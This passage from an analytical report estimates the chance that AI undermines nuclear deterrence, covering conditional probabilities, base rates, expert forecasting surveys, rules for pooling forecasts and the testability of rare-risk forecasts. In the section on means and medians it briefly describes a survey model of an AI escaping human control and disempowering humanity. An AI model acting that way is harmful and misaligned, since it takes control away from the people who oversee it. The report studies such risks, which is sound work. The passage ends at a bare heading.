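Pimpale's longer version estimates that a country would need two to five years to break out after gaining a sufficient AI lead. A rival that relied on new submarines would be too late. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States formally began building the first of its new class of missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. Tunnels and decoys might be ready in time, since Pimpale expects defenders to build them relatively quickly.

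The attacker also has to make and launch the satellites and interceptors, and Fearon notes that engineering, production and training always come between an idea and its use. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, is three years, which is enough time for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project. An AI lead would be decisive only if it shortened the attacker's building times much more than the defender's.

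The probability that AI ends nuclear deterrence depends on which country is the defender, so a single estimate would lump different cases together. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even after winning the race to AGI, because China has its own AI industry to help it adapt. Russia has a larger and more varied arsenal than China but little AI, so it would benefit less from having time to adapt. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm than either.

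One side's slow adaptation has given the other an opening before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Winter-Levy says this never made a splendid first strike possible. Pimpale, less reassuringly, writes that many Americans in the 1980s thought the country was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, and that a secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Deterrence still survived a long period in which one side adapted slowly. It might not survive a much shorter period in which every requirement got easier at once, and the calculation depends heavily on whether it would.

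### How the steps multiply

The probability of meeting all six requirements, A₁ to A₆, is

P(all six) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₆ | A₁, …, A₅)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the steps are independent, earlier successes don't change the later probabilities, and the analyst can multiply six separate estimates. Suppose each step has a 45% chance. Then the probability that all six succeed is 0.45⁶, or about 0.8%.

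Now suppose the same analyst believes that there is a 30% chance of rapid AI progress. If it happens, each requirement has an 80% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 30% chance. The average for any single requirement is still 45%. But the total is now

0.3 × 0.8⁶ + 0.7 × 0.3⁶ = 7.9%

This is nearly ten times the earlier figure, even though the analyst would still give the same answer about any single step. The next table shows both calculations.

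| Requirements met | Chance of this step if independent | Running total | Chance of this step given the earlier ones, if AI progress affects them all | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 45% | 20% | 57% | 26% |
| 3 | 45% | 9.1% | 68% | 17% |
| 4 | 45% | 4.1% | 75% | 13% |
| 5 | 45% | 1.8% | 78% | 10% |
| 6 | 45% | 0.8% | 79% | 7.9% |

When progress affects every step, each success is evidence that progress is rapid, and so makes the next success more likely. For example, a country that had learned to track submarines with AI-designed drones would probably also be good at designing interceptors. Over 99% of the 7.9% comes from the rapid-progress case, so the analyst should focus mainly on how likely rapid progress is and how well defenders would cope with it.

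Dependence between the requirements can also lower the overall probability. A rival that sees interceptors going into orbit may hide its submarines better, so that meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet. The product of separate estimates would then be too high.

The list of steps can mislead as well. If an analyst adds four near-certain steps at 90% each, the total falls by a third, even if the earlier steps already implied them. Pimpale's list contains a step that this threat model may not need, because a state can remove a rival's second-strike capability without overcoming the nuclear taboo. He says himself that the leader would have enormous leverage even if it never fired a weapon. Dropping the taboo from the independent calculation raises the answer from 0.8% to 1.8%. (Some willingness to strike would still have to be believable, or the leverage would be worth little.)

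Some requirements are also partial substitutes. Pimpale notes that the better the missile defence, the less thorough the first strike has to be. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of finding all the submarines and an independent 30% chance of being able to intercept everything they launch. Its chance of success is 9% if it needs both and 51% if either is enough. The true figure is presumably somewhere in that wide range.

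Like listing too many steps, leaving out whole routes makes the estimate too low. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leading state that never tries to disarm its rival, so it doesn't need to find the rival's submarines. Instead, it demands one small concession after another, none worth a nuclear war, while using propaganda and deniable attacks to weaken the rival's economy and resolve. Such a state could easily misjudge which demand would be one too many, as the essay notes. But if this route had a 2% chance, again for illustration, it would be a bigger threat than the 0.8% chain.

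Gradual coercion can lead to domination while leaving the second-strike capability intact, so whether it belongs in the estimate depends on which loss the analyst is evaluating. Routes to domination can also overlap. Rapid AI progress would make both disarmament and gradual coercion more likely, and an analyst who added their probabilities would count some futures twice.

### What eighty quiet years can tell us

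Another approach is to estimate the probability from the historical record instead of step by step. In about eighty years of nuclear weapons, no state has removed a rival's established second-strike capability. Statisticians use formulas that allow for events that haven't happened yet, because dividing zero by eighty would give an implausible yearly probability of zero.

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if an event occurred in s of the past n years, the probability that it occurs next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no occurrences in eighty years, that is 1/82, or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives (s + ½)/(n + 1), which is 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. If the yearly risk is constant but unknown, the chance over the next ten years is about 11% with Laplace's rule and 6% with the Jeffreys prior.

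The factor of two comes entirely from the formulas. Laplace's rule in effect adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without, while the Jeffreys version adds half of each. Since the real record contains no events, the numerator comes entirely from these additions. Adding a tenth of each instead would give about 0.12% a year from the same eighty years. The record does rule out a high constant rate, since at 10% a year the chance of eighty years without the event would have been about one in 5,000. But it does little to distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 0.1% one.

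The estimate also depends on what counts as an event. Pimpale says that the United States had a brief window in the 1950s when it could have disarmed the Soviet Union. Counting that as one event raises the Laplace estimate to 2.4% and the Jeffreys estimate to 1.9%. It arguably shouldn't count, because the Soviet Union didn't yet have a secure second strike to lose, but a definition that covered any period of one-sided vulnerability would include it.

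The formulas also use no information about AI, so they would give the same 1.2% for any event that hasn't happened in eighty years, however far-fetched. The technology that is supposed to create the threat didn't exist for most of those years, which is one reason some people deny that the threat has a reference class. The ten-year figures happen to be close to the 7.9% from the rapid-progress example, but the two calculations share no evidence, and the match would disappear with a different prior.

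### When the mean and the median disagree

So far, each step has had one or two probabilities, but in practice estimates for a single step can range from under 1% to nearly 100%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, shows how this spread affects a multi-step estimate. Its model also has six steps, but it covers a different threat, an AI that escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity.

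Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. The simple mean of the results was perhaps around 15%, but the median was just under 3%. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean, which very small values lower much more than they lower the simple mean.

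The gap arises because a low answer sharply reduces the product, and a high answer can't raise it again. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. Six picks have a good chance of including at least one low answer. Most simulations therefore gave a low risk, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more and raised the mean.

Bates concludes that, if the model and the survey answers are sound, we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The expected loss could still be large, because an expected-value calculation uses the mean, which includes the rare cases where the risk is high. When the simulation's picks are independent, the average of the products should equal the product of the averages, so the simulation shows how lopsided the possibilities are but gives no reason to lower the mean.

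The example of rapid AI progress follows the same pattern. There was a 70% chance that the risk was 0.07% and a 30% chance that it was 26%, which gives a median of 0.07% and a mean of 7.9%. If losing the ability to retaliate counts as a loss of 40 units, as in the graded table, the expected loss is about 3.2 units using the mean and 0.03 using the median. A government that budgeted using the median would spend almost nothing on the danger, despite a 30% chance that it is serious.

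The spread still matters for choosing what to buy. A new submarine class that takes fifteen years to deliver would be ready in time only if progress were slow, and in that case there is hardly any risk to reduce. Decoys that take one year would help if progress were fast, which is the dangerous case. Finding out early how fast progress will be could also be very valuable, and Bates recommends spending more on that.

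Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, which is the main reason to distrust the low median. If someone thinks all six steps are likely for the same reason, picking each answer from a different person separates that person's high estimates. When asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave an average of 23.2%, a little above the product of their answers for the six steps. The difference could have several causes, but correlation between the steps would push the direct estimate above the product.

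### What the 2026 hacking results change

There is recent evidence for some of the steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Most of the tests measured how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because companies had also started spending far more on looking for them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked.

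British government tests support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

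These results bear most directly on suppressing launch on warning and disabling command networks, but even there the change is modest. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright and expects AI-discovered flaws to cause confusion or delay instead. States already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks, and they can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. None of the tests covered tracking submarines or shooting down missiles.

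The indirect effect could be larger. If the hacking results are evidence about only one requirement, they might raise its probability from 45% to 60%, and the total in the independent calculation would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%. But they may also be evidence of rapid AI progress in general. If they are twice as likely to appear when such progress is under way as when it is not, the chance of rapid progress rises from 30% to 46%, and the total from 7.9% to about 12%. These figures are again illustrative, but only the second increase would be large enough to change policy.

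Pimpale would favour the larger update, since he thinks AI abilities have improved at roughly the same rate in many fields. A good reason to be more cautious is that the result of a software attack is known within seconds, while an interceptor has to be built and flown. In the longer version of his argument, Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit how much even unlimited intelligence could speed up research. Better evidence may come from the radar satellites that the United States plans to start launching in 2028, if AI makes them much cheaper to build or lets them follow a submarine that is trying to hide.

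## What the absence of expert consensus does and does not show

The calculations so far have used the numbers of one imaginary analyst. A real government hears from many analysts, and on AI their estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Disagreement alone, even among serious people, doesn't show that a threat is too speculative to spend money on, as some people conclude. Nor does it show, as others conclude, that nobody can rule the threat out and its probability must therefore be substantial. Either conclusion would require knowing who disagrees and what evidence they have.

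Expert disagreement about the probability of a threat doesn't show that the probability is low. If one expert puts it at 20% and another at 60%, neither thinks the threat is negligible. Ignoring the threat because experts disagree also means accepting the lowest estimate, even though the sceptics may have no better evidence than anyone else.

Disagreement among experts doesn't make the probability large. Estimates of 0.0001% and 0.01% differ by a factor of 100, but both are tiny. On a panel of five, one expert who estimates 20% adds 4 percentage points to the average. On a panel of a hundred where everyone else estimates 0.01%, that expert brings the average to only about 0.2%. Counting how many experts hold each view can also mislead, because ten experts who rely on the same influential essay provide little more evidence than one.

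### The 2022 tournament and its sequel

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this kind of disagreement in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts about threats to humanity in four stages, first alone and then in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments.

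Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for long-range questions the organisers asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who came closest got higher scores.

In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while the median among the 30 AI experts who answered was 12%. The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if the population fell below 5,000. The medians for extinction caused by AI were 0.38% and 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

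Participants who scored better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk, but those scores may be a poor guide to which camp is right. The top fifth of AI experts, who put catastrophe at 3%, were only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and many of them may have known and argued with each other for years.

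The camps agreed much more about money. Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing yet. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests this was because they considered AI underfunded relative to what others were already spending. The answers show that people who disagree greatly about probabilities can still nearly agree on where to spend additional money. They don't show that either group wanted a larger total budget for reducing existential risks, because participants weren't offered alternatives such as schools or hospitals.

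*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes how the organisers tried again with 22 people chosen because their views differed. The participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. After long discussions, the concerned group's estimate was about 20% and the sceptics' was about 0.12%, both close to where they had started.

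The organisers chose participants from opposite sides, so that gap of more than 160 times can't measure how divided the experts are, although people sometimes quote it that way. It instead suggests that talking for longer, even in good faith, may not produce a number both sides accept.

### What the newer panels measure

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported early results that showed few differences between experts and superforecasters, and no systematic differences between professional fields. Most of the panel's questions are about AI's progress and effects, and the two groups seem to agree more on these than they did in 2022 on questions about catastrophe.

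Experts and superforecasters also have similar expectations about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the spring 2026 round, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

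The next round covered harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the median for the public was 35%.

The panel defined catastrophe as the tournament did, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. That fivefold difference is almost as large as the gap between the two camps in 2022. Some of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists could therefore be about how fast AI will progress, although the tournament didn't test this directly.

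None of these forecasts is about the balance of power. If one country disarmed every rival without killing anyone, the shift would be enormous but would not count as a catastrophe in either study. A forecast date for AGI does not indicate who would gain from it.

The closest thing to a forecast of a power shift comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in late 2025. Only 7% expected the United States to be the world's dominant power in 2036, and 4% expected China to be. Around nine in ten expected the two to compete for supremacy.

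The same survey found that 58% expected AGI by 2036. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% must expect AGI without American or Chinese dominance. This is some evidence against equating the arrival of AGI with a decisive strategic advantage, at least over ten years.

However, the 7% is the share of people who chose an outcome, not its probability. If all 447 had given American dominance a 30% chance and continued rivalry a 60% chance, nobody would have chosen dominance, and a reader might have concluded that the experts saw no chance of it.

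A majority can also be wrong. In the same survey, 58% expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Two of the Atlantic Council's own economists called this "very likely wrong" because, at 2025 growth rates, China would not overtake the United States until 2041.

In a Council on Foreign Relations survey, a narrow majority expected the most advanced AI to spread widely by 2035, but that result doesn't supply a probability either. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, asked respondents to place a slider on a scale from a few capable actors to dozens. An answer of 70 is therefore a position on that scale, not a 70% probability. A younger panel would have produced the opposite majority, since 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, against 32% of those aged 65 or over, the largest age group.

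Other forecasters have asked about parts of the problem. In the 2026 round on harm, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. That might affect their alliances, but it need not let one state dominate another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* used narrower indicators, such as whether the United States or China would put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028. None of these results gives the probability of a decisive strategic advantage, and the 12% and 20% figures should not be used as estimates of it.

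### Turning five answers into one

Suppose someone did ask the right question, and five experts put the probability at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 5.2% and the median is 1%.

A third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability. This method, called the geometric mean of odds, gives about 0.7%.

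The choice of rule changes the decision. The earlier measure halves a threat's probability and breaks even when that probability starts at 1%. After costs, the mean gives an expected gain of about 2.1 units, the median gives exactly zero, and the geometric mean gives a loss of about 0.2. The next table shows how a change in the panel affects each rule's result.

| Rule | Original five | Highest answer rises from 20% to 40% | Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to one in a billion | Two more experts join at 0.01% |
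|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2% | 9.2% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The argument for the mean is that only one of the experts may be right. If an official gives each of the five an equal chance of being right, then by the laws of probability the official's estimate must be the average, 5.2%. Using the mean also makes the pooled expected loss equal to the average of the experts' expected losses. The drawback is that one expert can dominate the result. The expert at 20% accounts for more than three-quarters of the mean and could nearly double it by moving to 40%.

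The median protects against this, because one careless or attention-seeking expert can't move it far. That makes it a sensible way to report what a typical respondent thinks, and the tournament's organisers used it for their headline results. But it discards a lot of information. If the two most worried experts had both seen secret evidence and moved to 90%, the median would still be 1%. It can also jump when the membership changes, as in the last column of the table.

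Supporters of the geometric mean of odds appeal to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, under which each new piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by some factor. If a test result doubled all five experts' odds, the geometric mean would double too, so the analyst would get the same result by pooling the estimates before or after the update. With the ordinary mean, the result depends on the order, since updating the five estimates and then averaging them gives 9.0%, while averaging first and then updating gives 9.9%.

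The geometric mean is also sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, which is a strength if the people who give them have good reasons but a serious weakness if they don't. In the table, one sceptic who moves from one in ten thousand to one in a billion cuts the answer tenfold, and a sceptic who said zero would cut it to zero.

The arithmetic mean is the natural choice for an expected-value calculation when the experts hold rival theories and the official can't tell which is right. The geometric mean makes more sense when they are all making noisy estimates from similar evidence. Disagreement about AI and the balance of power seems closer to the first case, since analysts differ over basic matters such as whether progress will accelerate. That favours the arithmetic mean, but the official still needs a reason to weight the experts equally, especially if the one who estimated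 20% was chosen for the panel because they were well known for that estimate.

None of these rules makes the underlying uncertainty go away, and agreement wouldn't either. The spread in a panel's forecasts has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for roughly half of the total uncertainty across its questions. Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2035 and another in 2055, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The standard deviation of their combined forecast is about 14 years. If they both expected 2045 instead, it would still be ten years, so complete agreement would remove less than a third of the spread.

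### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement among experts comes from definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because one is predicting an invention and the other its effects. A claim about the balance of power involves a third kind of event, which also has no agreed definition.

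Clearer definitions would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace this to three questions:

- whether more data and computing power will take today's methods all the way to AGI
- how quickly AGI would spread through the economy and society
- how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, and whether outsiders would see it in time to respond

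The speed of improvement matters most for a sudden shift in power, and the speed of adoption for a slow one.

The first question may explain the split in the Council on Foreign Relations survey. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects progress to keep requiring huge amounts of computing power, which would leave advanced AI with a few rich actors, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI smaller and cheaper.

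These questions rest on differences in how people think the world generally behaves, which no single measurement would settle. In the 2022 tournament, sceptics argued that the logistics of killing so many people would be extremely hard and that humans would defend themselves. Worried participants replied that an AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once. In the dispute over nuclear deterrence, one side similarly examines the obstacles one by one, while the other fears a change that weakens all of them together.

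The tournament's follow-up questions suggest how much the forecasts depend on worldview. When the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so the shared assumption removed only some of the disagreement. Most of what remained was presumably about what AGI would do.

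Selection also affects the numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 specialists, warns that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do. The same kind of selection occurs when people choose a career. Suppose 1,000 students make random guesses about AI risk, and only those who guess above 5% go on to study it. A survey of these new specialists would find that they all put the risk above 5%, even though their estimates were still random guesses.

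*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worried, or perhaps people who are already worried seek out the arguments. A one-off survey can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to recruit people with no opinion, teach the arguments to a random half of them, and compare how far each half's estimates moved.

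Superforecasters have gone through a filter of their own. They earned the title mostly on short-range political and economic questions, where expecting things to continue roughly as before is often a good strategy. That habit could make them sensibly calm about AI or blind to a rare break with the past. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI should count for more. (Whether such forecasts deserve any role in policy is a further dispute, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they don't.)

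Knowledge relevant to nuclear deterrence is split between at least two professions, so averaging experts' overall estimates can be a mistake. In an invented example, an AI researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of rapid AI progress and a 40% chance that such progress would expose a rival's nuclear forces, which makes 20% overall. A submarine specialist puts the same two chances at 5% and 2%, which makes 0.1%. The average of their totals is about 10%, but using each person's estimate only for the part they know about gives 50% times 2%, or 1%.

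Dividing the work like this is only useful if the submarine specialist knows what kind of AI to imagine. If one specialist takes "rapid progress" to mean slightly better sonar software and the other takes it to mean AI that can do the work of a million engineers, their estimates shouldn't be multiplied together. The two should at least agree on a description of the technology before anyone asks them for a probability. Few respondents are likely to be strong in both fields. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 73% rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39% said the same about AI.

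### Should the experts defer to one another?

Philosophers have long debated how people should respond to disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging the evidence as they are. In a standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, and neither has reason to trust their own arithmetic over the other's. "Conciliatory" philosophers say that both should become much less confident, and that the same applies to harder subjects. If the two groups in the 2024 study had followed this advice, they would have moved from 20% and 0.12% towards a figure in between, perhaps 10% (the mean) or 1.7% (the geometric mean of odds).

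"Steadfast" philosophers reply that the evidence itself still counts, so a person who has reasoned correctly shouldn't have to abandon the right answer because somebody equally clever has made a mistake. But both sides think they have reasoned correctly. Conciliatory philosophers therefore want an independent reason for giving an opponent's judgment less weight, such as a bad record or a conflict of interest, and don't accept the disagreement about AI itself as one.

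Such reasons are hard to find here. Superforecasters can point to their accuracy on short-range questions and AI experts to their technical knowledge, so each side can argue that the other isn't a peer. Most officials have no expert estimate of their own to defend, so they can't be steadfast. They have to decide how much weight to give other people's views, which brings back the problem of aggregation.

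Pushing experts to agree also has a practical drawback. If the five experts in the example conferred and all reported 1%, the official would no longer know that one of them had started at 20%, or why. A government should want experts to share evidence freely but report their own estimates separately.

### Acting before the experts agree

Sarma and colleagues argue that "waiting for consensus is not viable". Reasonable experts disagree on substantive grounds, and the disagreement may last until events settle it. If AGI then arrives quickly, it will be too late to prepare. In comparable cases, such as a possible attack on Taiwan, military planners prepare without first agreeing on how likely the event is.

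This is a convincing argument against doing nothing until everyone agrees, but it doesn't show how much to do. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that appeals to catastrophic risks can be used to justify almost any level of precautionary spending, and that the losses from excessive caution are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. They favour preparations that would be useful in many futures. Officials could also wait for specific evidence rather than consensus. For instance, they could delay an expensive programme until AI does a certain share of AI research, as long as the programme would still be ready in time.

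Some people even treat the uncertainty as a reason to act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol where about 80 participants broadly agreed that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for early planning. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was a partner in the event and helped fund it, so this view may be less common outside the meeting.

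Uncertainty about a threat's probability adds to the value of planning when the government can learn more later and change course. A contingency plan allows that, but a fixed twenty-year commitment mostly doesn't. Uncertainty alone doesn't change the expected loss, which is the same for a threat with a known probability of 5% and one that is equally likely to have a probability of 0% or 10%.

A different objection comes from the tradition in political philosophy associated with John Rawls, which holds that a government may use its power over citizens only if it can justify doing so with reasons that reasonable citizens could accept. Taxes, restrictions on research and the risk of war all fall on people who never agreed to the 20% estimate. If the experts are split, a citizen who sides with the sceptics can ask why the government is imposing the other camp's view, and saying that time is short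 doesn't answer the question.

A defender of early action can reply that citizens need to accept the reasons for a policy but don't have to agree on one probability. People who disagree about the chance of a fire can still agree to pay for a fire station. Doing nothing also needs a justification, because it leaves worried citizens exposed to a danger they can't protect themselves against. But the objection gets stronger as a policy gets more coercive or dangerous. Someone who puts the threat at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% could probably both accept a small budget for testing AI systems. A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's data centres would have a much harder time justifying to the first person its use of the second person's estimate.

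## Whether the numbers can be trusted or tested

Someone who puts a threat at 1% might accept another person's estimate of 20% if that person had often been right about similar threats. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has such a record for human extinction caused by AI, so governments should not base policy on estimates of it. They don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability, but they say these estimates have no basis that a sceptic could check.

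### Three ways to justify a probability

In their account, a forecaster can base an estimate on past cases, a theory or personal judgment. Past cases work well for car insurance, where using a different set of data might change the estimate by 20%. They work less well in geopolitics, although the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends using them even for events as unusual as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Extinction from AI is even more unusual. Analysts have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

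A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No recorded asteroid impact has ended civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier, and it has no bearing on whether people could control AGI.

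The remaining basis for the numbers is judgment, backed by a record of accurate forecasts about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a brilliant election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this prediction, because skill at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to forecasting alien landings.

They also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because of who becomes a forecaster or AI researcher and partly because of how forecasters are scored. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Someone torn between 0.01% and 1% should therefore answer towards the top of that range.

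This is true, but the distortion is smaller than it seems. If the two values are equally likely, the answer with the best expected score is their mean, about 0.5%, which is also the number to use in an expected-value calculation.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

A forecaster who gives a one-in-a-million danger a 1% chance is wrong by a factor of ten thousand, but the forecast will almost always look accurate because the event almost never happens. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take to detect a smaller error of this kind.

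They use two scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Both are penalties here, so lower is better.

One imaginary forecaster always gives the true probability, p. The other is cautious and also knows p, but never answers below a floor, ε, of 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions. On those questions the cautious forecaster's expected Brier penalty is higher by (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, the difference is

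∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

For the log score, the average difference is about ε²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

Luck easily hides differences this small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For that to shrink to the size of the difference, N must be about

- log score: 0.1/(2.5 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸
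- Brier score: 0.1/(3.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 9 × 10¹¹

They round these figures to a hundred million and a trillion, and conclude that nobody could use a track record to detect systematic exaggeration of rare risks.

But their two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and nearly all the noise comes from questions on which the forecasters would have agreed. That noise cancels out if both answer the same questions. The calculation for this case is original to this report.

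Let d be the cautious forecaster's extra Brier penalty on one question. It is zero unless p is below ε. When p is below ε, there are two possibilities:

- The event doesn't happen, and d = ε² − p², a tiny loss.
- The event happens, and d ≈ −2(ε − p), a much larger gain, because the cautious forecaster gave it the higher probability.

The mean of d over all questions is still ε³/3. Its variance comes almost entirely from the rare events that happen:

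∫₀^ε p × 4(ε − p)² dp = ε⁴/3

For the accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the mean must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so

N ≈ 1.645² × variance/mean² = 2.7 × (ε⁴/3)/(ε³/3)² = 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000

Under the log score, the mean and the variance are both about ε²/4, which gives N ≈ 10.8/ε², or about 108,000.

| Scoring rule | Forecasters answer different questions | Forecasters answer the same questions | Of these, questions with p below 1% |
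|---|---|---|---|
| Log | about 10⁸ | about 108,000 | about 1,100 |
| Brier | about 10¹² | about 81,000 | about 800 |

So the answer is roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, of which only about a thousand do any work. There is a simple way to check this. On a thousand such questions, the cautious forecaster always says 1%, which implies ten events. The true probabilities average 0.5%, so about five happen. Telling five from ten is difficult but possible. (With so few events, the 95% is only approximate.)

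An organiser could skip most of the easy questions and ask about a thousand things that everyone considers very unlikely. That would be a big project, since the 2022 tournament asked only 172 questions, but a thousand questions is far fewer than a trillion.

The improvement has limits. With a floor of 0.01%, the same formula requires about 100,000 very rare questions. The questions must also be largely independent, and a thousand questions about AI progress would not be. A forecaster who did well on rare earthquakes and bank failures might still be bad at forecasting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's statistical objection is therefore weaker than they suggest, but their doubt about whether skill carries over remains unanswered.

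### Unreliable in both directions

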